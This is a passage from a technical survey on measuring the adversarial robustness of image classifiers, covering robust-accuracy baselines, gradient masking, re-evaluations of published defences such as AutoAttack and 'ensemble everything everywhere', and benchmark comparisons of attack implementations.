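In Djilani and colleagues' results, robust accuracy rises by half, from 25.32% to 38.14%, between a small defended network (ResNet-18) and a much larger one trained with the same defence (WideResNet-50-2). AutoAttack's success rate falls only from 50.53% to 42.87%, so the share of inputs on which it fails grows by about 15%. Most of the larger network's gain in robust accuracy therefore comes from its higher clean accuracy. Their printed formula for the success rate counts every changed prediction, over all inputs,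 and doesn't divide by clean accuracy. Their stated reason supports a survival rate, but the formula is closer to the top row of the table above. The comparison between the two networks comes out the same way on either reading.

The case against dividing is that users care how many inputs a classifier gets wrong. Out of 1,000 attacked inputs, model A gets 430 wrong and model B gets 510 wrong. It makes no difference to the user that B would have got 300 of its 510 wrong without the attack. Model A is also the better choice when attacks are rare. If a share q of the inputs is under attack, a model's overall accuracy is (1 − q) · A + q · A′, where A is its accuracy on clean inputs and A′ its accuracy on attacked ones. Model A is more accurate on both, so its overall accuracy is higher for every value of q. Model B has the smaller drop, so choosing by drop would mean choosing the model that is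 less accurate at every rate of attack.

One defense of the survival rate is that B's clean accuracy might be easy to improve, and B would then overtake A if its survival rate stayed at 0.70. But the survival rate could fall as accuracy improves, because the inputs B would newly get right are harder to classify. Many of them probably lie close to the boundary between two labels, where a small change to the input is enough to change the label B assigns.

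The survival rate is also flawed because it is calculated on a different set of inputs for each model. Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, model A gets right all 700 that B gets right, plus another 250 harder ones. After the attack A still has 570 correct answers; suppose also that 520 of them are among the shared 700 and 50 among the harder 250. On the shared inputs, A then survives 74% of the time and B 70%. A is more stable on the inputs where the two can be compared, and its overall survival rate is lower, at 60%, only because it also got the harder inputs right before the attack.

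Testing every model only on the inputs that all of them classify correctly before the attack removes this problem. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, normally with 500 inputs. But the shared set leaves out the hard cases, and adding one poor model to the comparison can shrink the set and change every model's score.

### Robust accuracy can rise while survival falls

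Suppose a developer improves a model's clean accuracy from 70% to 80%, and its survival rate falls from 0.70 to 0.65. Robust accuracy rises from 49% to 52%, so the model makes fewer errors under attack. But the attack now breaks a larger share of the model's correct answers, so it would be wrong to report that the model had become harder to attack.

Researchers took this arithmetic apart in two ways around 2020. Zhang and colleagues worked with errors, which add where the accuracies multiply:

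robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. Boundary error equals the absolute drop when the drop is calculated from true robust accuracy. If the figures for models A and B are exact, A's robust error of 43% is 5% natural error plus 38% boundary error, and B's 51% is 30% natural error plus 21% boundary error.

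The split led to a training method, TRADES, which minimises a loss for wrong answers plus a penalty for any difference between the outputs on a clean image and on its attacked version. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. In the problem with the strips, training leads to the perfect classifier when nearly all the weight is on the loss for wrong answers and to the constant one when nearly all of it is on the penalty, so tuning the weight means choosing a point between the two.

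Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, split robust accuracy differently. An input is robust if the classifier labels it correctly and keeps that label under every allowed change. They called the share of inputs whose label never changes "perturbation stability", and argued that the real trade-off is between clean accuracy and stability, with robust accuracy as the outcome. They trained networks of the same depth but different widths (numbers of units per layer) on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255. Stability got worse as width increased, although researchers had commonly assumed that adversarial training works better on wider networks.

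The table gives some of their results. The survival rates come from dividing their robust accuracies by their clean accuracies.

| Training | Width | Clean accuracy | Survival rate | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1 | 77.30% | 62.1% | 47.99% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 5 | 85.82% | 59.3% | 50.87% |
| TRADES, penalty weight 6 | 1 | 76.26% | 62.7% | 47.81% |
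| TRADES, penalty weight 6 | 5 | 84.44% | 64.5% | 54.45% |
| TRADES, penalty weight 21 | 1 | 68.95% | 67.1% | 46.26% |

The wider network is a real example of the pattern above. With ordinary adversarial training, its robust accuracy is nearly 3 points higher than the narrower network's, but its survival rate is nearly 3 points lower.

The paper's finding that wider networks are more fragile holds up for ordinary adversarial training, but in the TRADES comparison at a penalty weight of 6, it depends on counting consistent mistakes as stability. Stability falls slightly, from 69.33% at width 1 to 68.27% at width 5, but the survival rate rises. The two scores move in opposite directions because stability also counts wrong answers that stay the same. Subtracting robust accuracy from stability gives the share of all inputs that were stably wrong, which was 21.5% for the narrow network and 13.8%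 for the wide one. The wide network's stability was lower because it made fewer of these consistent mistakes.

The two TRADES rows for width 1 show that tuning a model for the smallest relative drop can lower its robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried six penalty weights from 6 to 21. The narrow network's survival rate rose at every step, so a developer who wanted the smallest relative drop would have picked 21. But robust accuracy peaked at 48.01% with a weight of 9, and was lower at 21 than at 6. By 21, clean accuracy had also fallen by more than 7 points. Wider networks benefited from a heavier penalty. At width 10, raising the weight from 6 to 18 increased robust accuracy from 54.18% to 56.43%, and Wu and colleagues recommend increasing the penalty along with the width.

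### Chance as a baseline

An attack can push a classifier's accuracy below the level of guessing, which is 10% with ten equally common classes. A guesser's errors are unrelated to the correct label, but an attacker knows that label and steers the classifier away from it, so accuracy can fall to zero, as it does for the perfect classifier in the strips. This causes a problem for a ratio that measures performance from chance instead of from zero, (A′ − 0.10) / (A − 0.10). For a model that falls from 90% to 5%, the ratio is −0.06, which is hard to interpret as a share.

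The constant classifier is still a useful reference point, because its accuracy is what a user could get by ignoring the input. The uncompressed CIFAR-10 network that Zhao and colleagues tested kept 7.87% of its clean accuracy under PGD, so its robust accuracy was below 8%. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have scored 10%, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes.

### When the original inputs are missing

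Sometimes testers have only the altered inputs. A collection of drawings and paintings of dogs, for instance, has no matching set of original photographs. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models on masks, corruptions, changes of artistic style and other alterations of this sort, and used a substitute clean set that resembled the missing originals:

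estimated attack success rate = (accuracy on the substitute − accuracy on the altered inputs) / accuracy on the substitute

To check the estimate, they ran all 36 models on 19 attacks for which the originals do exist. Over these 684 cases, the estimate was too low by 3.09 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93. The extra term in the identity explains the error. Some alterations turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the estimate subtracts these from the right answers turned wrong.

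With the originals as the clean set, the bias is (1 − A) · R / A. For a model with 80% clean accuracy, a bias of 3.09 points means that about one initial error in eight became correct. With the same share of errors corrected, a model with 60% clean accuracy would have a bias of 8.2 points. The estimate therefore understates the attack success rate most for the least accurate models. Zimmerli and colleagues say that it still ranks models consistently, which seems plausible for large differences but not for differences of two or three points. Their headline result is a difference of about that size. Ten times more training data is associated with an attack success rate about 3.2 points lower. If the models trained on less data are also less accurate, the bias would hide part of this trend, so it probably didn't create it.

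The check doesn't cover a second source of error. If the substitute images are easier than the lost originals, the estimated drop is too large. Suppose a model scores 60% on the altered images and would have scored 75% on the originals, a relative drop of 20%. If it scores 80% on the substitutes, the estimated drop is 25%. The check can't measure how often this happens because it is limited to attacks with surviving originals.

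### Transfer success divided by white-box success

For attacks built on one model and tried on another, Wang and colleagues use a baseline that has nothing to do with clean accuracy:

normalised transfer success = transfer success rate / white-box success rate on the target

The white-box rate is the attack's success rate when the adversarial inputs are built on the target itself. Dividing by it is meant to correct for how well the target resists the attack in general. With PGD at 4/255, inputs built on a defended ResNet-50 fooled a defended ViT-B 8.4% of the time and a defended ConvNeXt-B 1.4% of the time, a sixfold difference. But the white-box rate was also much higher for ViT-B (42.0%) than for ConvNeXt-B (14.2%). Dividing by these rates gives 0.20 and 0.10, a twofold difference, so much of the original difference came from ConvNeXt-B's greater general resistance to the attack.

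The normalised score can mislead when it is used to compare two attacks. Against ViT-B, inputs built on a defended Swin-B succeeded 13.6% of the time with PGD and 13.8% with OPS, an attack designed for transfer, so the two are about equally dangerous to the defender. Yet the normalised score is 0.32 for PGD and 0.79 for OPS, only because OPS is much weaker with full access, where it succeeds 17.4% of the time against 42.0% for PGD. An attack can thus get a high normalised score by performing poorly with full access, which is the easier task. Wang and colleagues propose the ratio for comparing targets, and they compare PGD with OPS using the raw success rates.

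Small denominators are another weakness. With OPS, the white-box rate on ConvNeXt-B was 4.4%, or 22 of the 500 inputs, and the transfer rate from ResNet-50 was 0.8%, or 4 inputs. The normalised value is 4/22, or 0.18, but two more transfer successes would have raised it to 0.27.

### Sampling error

For an accuracy p measured on n independent inputs, the 95% margin for chance in the choice of inputs is roughly:

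±1.96 · √( p · (1 − p) / n )

When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 3 points either way for 1,000 inputs and 1 point for 10,000. More inputs narrow this margin but don't make up for a weak attack.

The ratio of robust to clean accuracy is uncertain in its denominator as well as its numerator. Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 45%. If both come from the same 1,000 inputs, the survival rate is estimated from the 900 that were classified correctly before the attack, and its margin of error is 3.3 points. If they come from two separate sets of 1,000, as with a substitute clean set, the margin is 3.6 points. If accuracy instead falls from 60% to 30%, the ratio is still 0.50, but the margins are 4.0 and 5.4 points. Relative drops are therefore least reliable for the models with the lowest clean accuracy.

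Testing two models on the same inputs makes it much easier to tell which is better. If their robust accuracies are 52% and 49%, each measured on a separate set of 1,000 inputs, the margin of error on the difference is 4.4 points, and the 3-point gap could easily be chance. If they share the same 1,000 inputs, both models will probably succeed or both fail on most of them, and those inputs cancel out of the difference. If only the better model is right on 80 inputs and only the other on 50, the margin shrinks to 2.2 points, and the gap is just large enough to distinguish from chance. To calculate this, a reader needs the results for each input, or at least the two counts of disagreements.

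### Which baseline answers which question

Robust accuracy, with no baseline subtracted or divided out, is the right number for choosing a classifier to deploy, alongside clean accuracy and the score of the best constant answer on the same data. The absolute drop is useful to someone already running a classifier who wants to know how many errors an attack would add. For model A, it is 380 additional errors per 1,000 attacked inputs, which is also the most that blocking the attack could prevent. The drop shouldn't be used to choose between classifiers, because it rises with clean accuracy even when the same fraction of correct answers survives the attack.

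The survival rate (or its complement, the relative drop) helps researchers test whether a change in training or design makes correct answers harder to overturn. It works best on inputs that all the models classify correctly before the attack. It also needs to be read alongside clean accuracy, which shows whether a model has become more stable only by getting worse at telling classes apart. Normalised transfer success has a narrower use, which is to compare how far one attack carries over to several targets.

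Authors who report three counts let readers calculate robust accuracy, both drops and the survival rate, and so don't have to choose among them. The counts are the number of inputs, the number classified correctly before the attack, and the number classified correctly both before and after it.

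## Published defences attacked again

A weak attack can leave measured robust accuracy far above true robust accuracy. Most of what researchers know about the size of this gap comes from re-evaluations, in which someone attacks a published defence (a classifier designed or trained to withstand adversarial inputs) with a better method, within the original budget. Dozens of published scores have fallen this way, some by two or three points and some to zero. A large fall is usually caused by gradient masking, where adversarial inputs exist but the gradient doesn't lead the attack to them.

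### How a gradient becomes useless

A neural network computes a raw score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose an image scores 8 for the correct class, 4 for the runner-up and 2 for a third class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts these scores into probabilities, giving the correct class 98%. The gradient of the loss shows which pixel changes would shift probability to the other classes. PGD follows this gradient until the label is wrong, when the scores might be 5, 6 and 2.

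Multiplying every raw score by 100 keeps the scores in the same order for every input, so the classifier's labels and adversarial inputs don't change. But the gap between the top two scores grows from 4 to 400, and the runner-up's probability falls to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. That is too small for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks normally use, so the computer stores it as zero. The computed loss then has zero gradient around the image, and PGD never leaves its starting point. Measured robust accuracy rises nearly to clean accuracy, while true robust accuracy stays the same.

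Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a published CIFAR-10 network whose clean accuracy was 81.30%. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only to 79.67%, because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. When they switched to a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's outputs, accuracy fell to 41.16%.

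A jagged loss defeats the attack in a different way. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, and the loss jumps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) plots the loss along a random direction and shows many such jumps within a change of 0.1%. Between two jumps the gradient is accurate, but it gives no information about the loss beyond the next jump. The designers of k-winners-take-all intended this effect, but others have produced it by accident. One defence took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm of the result, which changes nothing mathematically but ruins the gradient through rounding errors. Deleting that step was enough to break the defence.

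Randomness can have a similar effect. If the classifier adds fresh noise on every run, the gradient from one run may be useless on the next.

### Warning signs

More information, more steps or a larger budget can't hurt an attacker who makes good use of them. If they seem to, something is wrong with the attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed five results that should make a tester suspicious:

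- a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack;
- an attack that doesn't use the gradient succeeds more often than one that does;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds adversarial inputs where a gradient-based attack finds none;
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 contains versions of all five and adds further tests. One is to double the number of attack steps. If this finds more adversarial inputs, the original attack stopped too early. Another is to compare attacks input by input, because two attacks with the same average success may succeed on different inputs.

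These warning signs still appear. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes attacks on classifiers for paper ballots, including a small network called ResNet-20. With a budget of 255/255, which allows any picture, accuracy should be zero, but one many-step attack left it at 16%. On another version of the network, the one-step attack reduced accuracy to zero and the many-step attacks did not, which combines two of the signs. The researchers concluded that the cross-entropy loss was masking the gradient, and reworked their main attack.

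Passing a check for gradient masking is some evidence against masking but doesn't rule it out. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), the strongest network kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under an attack that doesn't use gradients. The gradient-based attack was stronger, as expected without masking, and the two attacks reached similar losses on most images. That makes masking less likely, although both attacks could still have missed the same adversarial inputs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although they don't cover every case of masking. Carlini and colleagues had warned against treating their own list this way. They expected some completely ineffective defences to pass every item, and noted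 that some of the strongest known defences fail a few.

One problem is that the tests for masking give only a yes or a no. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes several measures of it that take little compute. This fits the cases better because a masked network often has some real robustness too, so its score is too high but not worthless.

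### Two re-evaluations in 2018

Two teams reached similar conclusions in February 2018. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the error in a score a name, obscurity. They defined it with losses, but in terms of accuracy it amounts to:

obscurity = measured robust accuracy − true robust accuracy

Every stronger attack gives a lower bound on how much of a defence's earlier score was due to obscurity. If a new attack lowers the score from 75% to 10%, at least 65 points of the original score came from the first attack's failure to find adversarial examples that existed.

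Their own attack, SPSA, replaces the gradient with an estimate. It draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, and measures the loss L a short distance h away from the image in both directions:

estimated gradient = v · ( L(x + h·v) − L(x − h·v) ) / (2h)

The attack averages many such estimates and uses the average to take a step. Because h is a finite distance, each estimate reflects how the loss changes over a small region, so narrow spikes or flat spots distort it less than they distort an exact gradient at one point.

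Athalye and colleagues still used the gradient but changed how they computed it. If a defence contains a step with no usable gradient, their attack runs the defence normally but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. Many defences clean up the image before classifying it. Because the cleaned image is close to the original, the attack can compute the gradient as if the cleaning left the image unchanged. For randomised defences, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation.

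The table shows results for defences for which at least one of the two teams gave an earlier score. The two columns aren't comparable in detail because the teams used different budgets and different versions of some defences.

| Defence | Athalye and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend: moves the image to a more probable one nearby | 46% → 9% | 75% → under 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% → 0% | 36% → under 1% |
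| Image transformations such as compression and quilting | over 60% → 0% | 15% → 0% |
| Denoising network | not tested | 75% → 0% |
| Thermometer encoding: coarse on/off codes for brightness | 50% → 0% | not tested |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% → 30% | not tested |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47%, claim upheld | 47% → slightly under 47% |

In the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, accuracy was 67% on adversarial inputs built on a different network but 80% under the attack with full access. This was a warning sign, because an attack with full access should lower accuracy at least as much. The repaired attack reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The likely reason is that training used the same weak attack as the original evaluation, so the network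 was never trained on the inputs that later fooled it.

The "before" figures also need careful reading. The 32.8% for random resizing is a survival rate, because it covers only images that the classifier got right before the attack. PixelDefend lost 37 points in one study and at least 65 in the other, mostly because the two studies started from different original scores.

### AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers had published plenty of advice on how to test a defence, but Croce and Hein thought that advice alone wasn't working. Even papers that tried to follow it got their evaluations wrong, because someone had to choose the attacks and tune them for each defence. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

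The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. The large early steps explore the permitted region before smaller ones refine the result. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and a bad choice can leave the attack stuck.

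The second attack is the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio ("logit" is the technical name for a raw score). For an image that the classifier still gets right, with z₁, z₂ and z₃ as its three highest scores:

loss = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

With scores of 8, 4 and 2, this loss is −4/6, or −0.67. With scores of 800, 400 and 200, it is −400/600, which is also −0.67, so multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't flatten the loss. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time and tries the nine most promising.

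The third, FAB, is a minimum-distance attack. It follows the gradients of the raw scores, so a flat cross-entropy loss doesn't affect it. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Since each attack breaks down on some kind of network, the combination does much better than any one of them. Croce and Hein measured the worst breakdown of each attack by how far the accuracy it left exceeded the accuracy under the best of the four:

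| Attack | What it adds | Worst breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with automatic steps, cross-entropy loss | no step size to choose | 89 points |
| The same with the ratio loss | unaffected by the scale of the scores | under 12 points |
| FAB | searches for the nearest error | 59 points |
| Square Attack | needs no gradient | 70 points |

The 89 points come from a network that kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second.

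Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one network, where its figure was 0.03 points higher. In 13 cases the fall was more than 10 points, and in 8 of those it was more than 30. Most of the falls were smaller, with a median of about 4 points across the 46 networks in the main comparison.

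That minority included the two networks with the highest published scores among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255. Their scores fell from 68.7% to 36.45% and from 66.9% to 26.93%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, a defence from 2017, fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so it was more robust than both. When some scores are inflated, choosing the highest published score tends to select networks on which the original attack failed.

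Random defences needed a modified version that averages 20 gradients per step. All nine scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

AutoAttack can also measure robustness almost exactly. On one network for handwritten digits, it left 93.96% of the images correct, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so no attack could lower that score by more than 0.64 points.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

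An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence under test. According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any papers on defences included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether this made the newer scores correct, they attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, and substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked k-winners-take-all by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smooths out the jumps. This lowered accuracy from the published 13.1% to 0% for an ordinarily trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. The original tests used 20 to 40 steps and relied on attacks transferred from a separate copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues point out that transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so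 they can't refute a claimed accuracy much below 50%.

In another case the attack pursued the wrong goal. The defence adds noise to an input and rejects it as adversarial if the scores shift in an unusual way, and its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. PGD pushes the network toward extreme confidence in a wrong label, which this defence detects. So Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image of another class and altered the input until its raw scores matched that image's scores. The network always gave the wrong label, and the detector caught only 10% to 17% of the inputs. After they also made the altered inputs stable under noise, it caught none. A more powerful search for high-confidence errors wouldn't have helped, because those were easy to detect.

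A third defence combined three networks with four terms in its scores and a lot of randomness. Trying a few thousand random changes reduced its accuracy on handwritten digits to below 50%. Even an unaltered image had a 5% to 10% chance of being mislabelled each time it was submitted, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

The attacks needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues blame the way the designers had tested their work, often by reusing an attack adapted to an earlier defence. They offered their code or adversarial inputs to the designers of all thirteen defences, and every team acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which never replied.

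### Ensemble everything everywhere

A more recent case is "ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. The network receives several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, makes a prediction from several of its internal layers, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. This rule rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class. The defence took little compute to run, needed no adversarial training, and did well under AutoAttack. When an attack with no limit on the size of its changes started from a blank image and aimed for "cat", it produced recognisable cat features. Researchers associate this property with robust networks, and it suggested that the gradients were sound.

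Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked the original test. They retrained the network's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial input nearby, then ran the original attack on the retrained network. The attack should have succeeded every time, but it succeeded only 60% of the time. A plot of the loss showed large spikes, mostly due to the random noise.

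They then built a stronger attack in stages, at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more draws, adjusted steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
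| Better of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single gain came from removing CrossMax while building the attack. If CrossMax had been a real source of robustness, adversarial inputs built without it should have failed against the full defence. The test used only 100 images, so the final CIFAR-10 figure is uncertain by about 6 points, far too little to explain a fall of 51. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported higher scores for larger networks, some with adversarial training added, but they didn't release those networks, so the re-evaluation provides no direct evidence about them.

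The first version of the re-evaluation also had a serious mistake. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the limit on changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the final changes could be ten times larger than allowed. The corrected paper thanks Fort for finding the bug. Its authors now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program. Confirming an attack requires measuring the size of the change as well as running the classifier on the altered inputs.

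AutoAttack can succeed against random defences. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) studied ensembles that use a randomly chosen member on each run. Ordinary PGD failed against a diverse ensemble unless it averaged over the random draws, but AutoAttack was very effective. The paper also found strong gradient masking in networks without the usual causes, such as a compression step that destroys the gradient, so inspecting a design for suspicious parts isn't a reliable test for masking.

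### One standard test, or a new attack for every defence

RobustBench, the public ranking, exists because nobody could compare the numbers in different papers. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on every submitted network themselves, with the same budget and on the same dataset. By the 2021 version of their paper, they had published more than 120 evaluations and offered over 80 of the networks for download so that anyone could test a new attack on them all. An older website had relied on volunteers to send in adaptive attacks, and Croce and colleagues report that too few did.

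The ranking accepts only networks for which a standard test has a good record. A network must have a usable gradient, must give the same output every time, and must not solve an optimisation problem while it classifies. It also has a way to correct itself. Each entry has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy that anybody has achieved. For the three leading CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, at 8/255, the two columns were almost identical:

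| Rank in 2021 | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| 2 | 91.10% | 65.88% | 65.87% |
| 3 | 88.50% | 64.64% | 64.58% |

The extra attack behind the last column closely resembles those in AutoAttack, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Better evidence comes from the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, which researchers have attacked for years with many different methods. The network's accuracy under the three strongest attacks differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

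One entry, a network with k-winners-take-all, did need a large correction. Its designers had claimed 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack had found many adversarial inputs that the gradient attacks missed, which is one of the five warning signs. When the maintainers reran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The warning seems sensible, though it only catches masking that Square Attack can get around.

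Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, argue that testing a defence with attacks not designed for it is of very little use. Existing attacks and their settings come from experience with existing defences, and a new defence may stop them for reasons unrelated to robustness. A real attacker would study the defence and adapt the attack. Tramèr and colleagues go further and say that nobody can automate adapting attacks to defences. None of their strategies would have worked on all thirteen defences they attacked. A fixed public test also gives developers something to design against, and they can unintentionally end up with a network on which the test fails.

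Requiring an adaptive attack doesn't guarantee an accurate score. Nearly all of the same thirteen defences came with an adaptive attack by their designers, and the scores were still wrong. The quality of an adaptive attack depends on the skill and patience of the person who designs it, and the designer of a defence has little reason to want the attack to succeed. Adaptive-attack scores from different papers also can't be used to rank defences, because the attacks differ.

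The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test, and the maintainers of RobustBench ask for adaptive attacks as well. The disagreement is about how far a standard attack's record applies to a defence it has never been tested on. That record is a good guide for variants of adversarial training, which occupied the top of the ranking in 2021, but there is no such record for a new mechanism. "Ensemble everything everywhere" is random, so RobustBench's rules would have excluded it. Its 61.8%, like any AutoAttack score for a defence outside those rules, looks just like an entry in the ranking but lacks the evidence that makes the entries credible.

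### What the cases can't show

When attackers break a single defence, it is often fair to worry that they picked an easy target and that their success is weak evidence about other defences. The larger studies chose their targets more carefully. Athalye and colleagues took every paper at one 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences by venue and by idea, before they knew which would fail, and reported all of them.

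Even so, neither study shows how often published scores are wrong in general. If the nine papers were a random sample of all defences, seven failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%, but they all came from one conference in one year. Tramèr and colleagues chose only one defence for each idea, which favours unusual designs over the many small variations on adversarial training that tend to hold up. Croce and Hein tested only the networks they could obtain or retrain, and several authors never answered or had nothing to send. The missing networks may well be worse than the rest.

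The rate also depends on what counts as an error. In Croce and Hein's study, 48 of the 49 published scores were too high if any reduction counts, 13 if only reductions of more than 10 points count, and 8 if the threshold is 30 points. Most of the 48 errors can be ignored when asking whether a defence works at all, but not when comparing two defences that are 3 points apart.

Most published defences are never attacked again. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluates earlier defences for every ten that propose new ones. Re-evaluation is also slow. For the 2018 study, re-implementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them. A defence may therefore have kept its original score only because nobody has tried to lower it.

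## Controlled comparisons of attack effort and code

A re-evaluation usually changes several things at once. The new attack may differ in its loss, steps, restarts and software, so if accuracy falls from 60% to 10%, it is unclear which change caused the fall. Controlled comparisons keep the network, test images and perturbation budget fixed, and vary only how long the attack runs or which program runs it. Either can change a score by tens of points.

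### Counting effort in passes

The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's effort. An ordinary PGD step takes two passes through the network, one forward to compute the loss and one backward to compute the gradient. Other attacks restart several times or tune their own settings as they run, and can use many passes per step. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts passes and stops every attack after 2,000 per image, enough for 1,000 steps of ordinary PGD. It also keeps the best adversarial input each attack finds, because many published programs return only the last one, which may be worse.

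They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the attacks' original code, against nine networks. Five of the networks were for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, with one undefended network in each group. Nearly all the implementations ran with their default settings. They ran all 102 on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they left out some of the weaker ones to save computing time.

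### The optimality measure

The benchmark compares attacks by the smallest change with which each one fools the network on each image. Minimum-distance attacks return this directly. For attacks that take a fixed budget, the benchmark searches for the smallest budget at which they succeed. These distances give each attack a robustness curve for each network, and a stronger attack has less area under its curve.

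The benchmark then builds a best curve by taking, for each image, the smallest distance that any of the attacks found. Write ε₀ for the budget at which this best curve reaches zero, and A for clean accuracy. The score of an attack on one network is:

optimality = (A · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A · ε₀ − area under the best curve)

Each area is measured from a budget of zero to ε₀. The term A · ε₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds, so optimality is the share of the best known reduction in area that an attack achieves. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 1, and one that finds no adversarial example within ε₀ scores 0. The overall score is the average over the networks.

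Suppose a network classifies four images correctly before the attack:

| Image | Smallest distance found by any attack | Distance found by the attack being scored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | none |

Here ε₀ is 4. The area under each curve equals the average distance, counting a failed search as ε₀. The area is 2.5 for the best curve and 3 for the attack, so optimality is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 0.67.

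The measure's best curve comes only from the attacks in the benchmark, so an attack that scores 1 has only matched the best known result, which may still be far from the true minimum. The score is also sensitive to the hardest image, because that image sets ε₀. If the best distance for image 4 were 40 instead of 4, the same attack would score 0.98 without doing any better.

### One attack in different libraries

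The largest surprises came from different versions of the same attack. APGD, which AutoAttack uses, is the variant of PGD that sets its own step size. In the table, AdvLib and ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) are public libraries. ART is unrelated to the Robust ART benchmark.

| Images and norm | Better version | Optimality | Worse version | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | original code | 90.9% | ART | 26% |
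| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | original code | 97.5% | ART | 77.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib | 95.9% | original code | 36.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib | 97% | original code | 39.1% |

With no limit on the size of the change, the ART version fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on 98.8% of images, nearly as many as the original, so the 26% is not a success rate. But the ART version needed much larger changes than the original did, so a tester who ran it with an ordinary limit would have concluded that the networks were more robust than they are.

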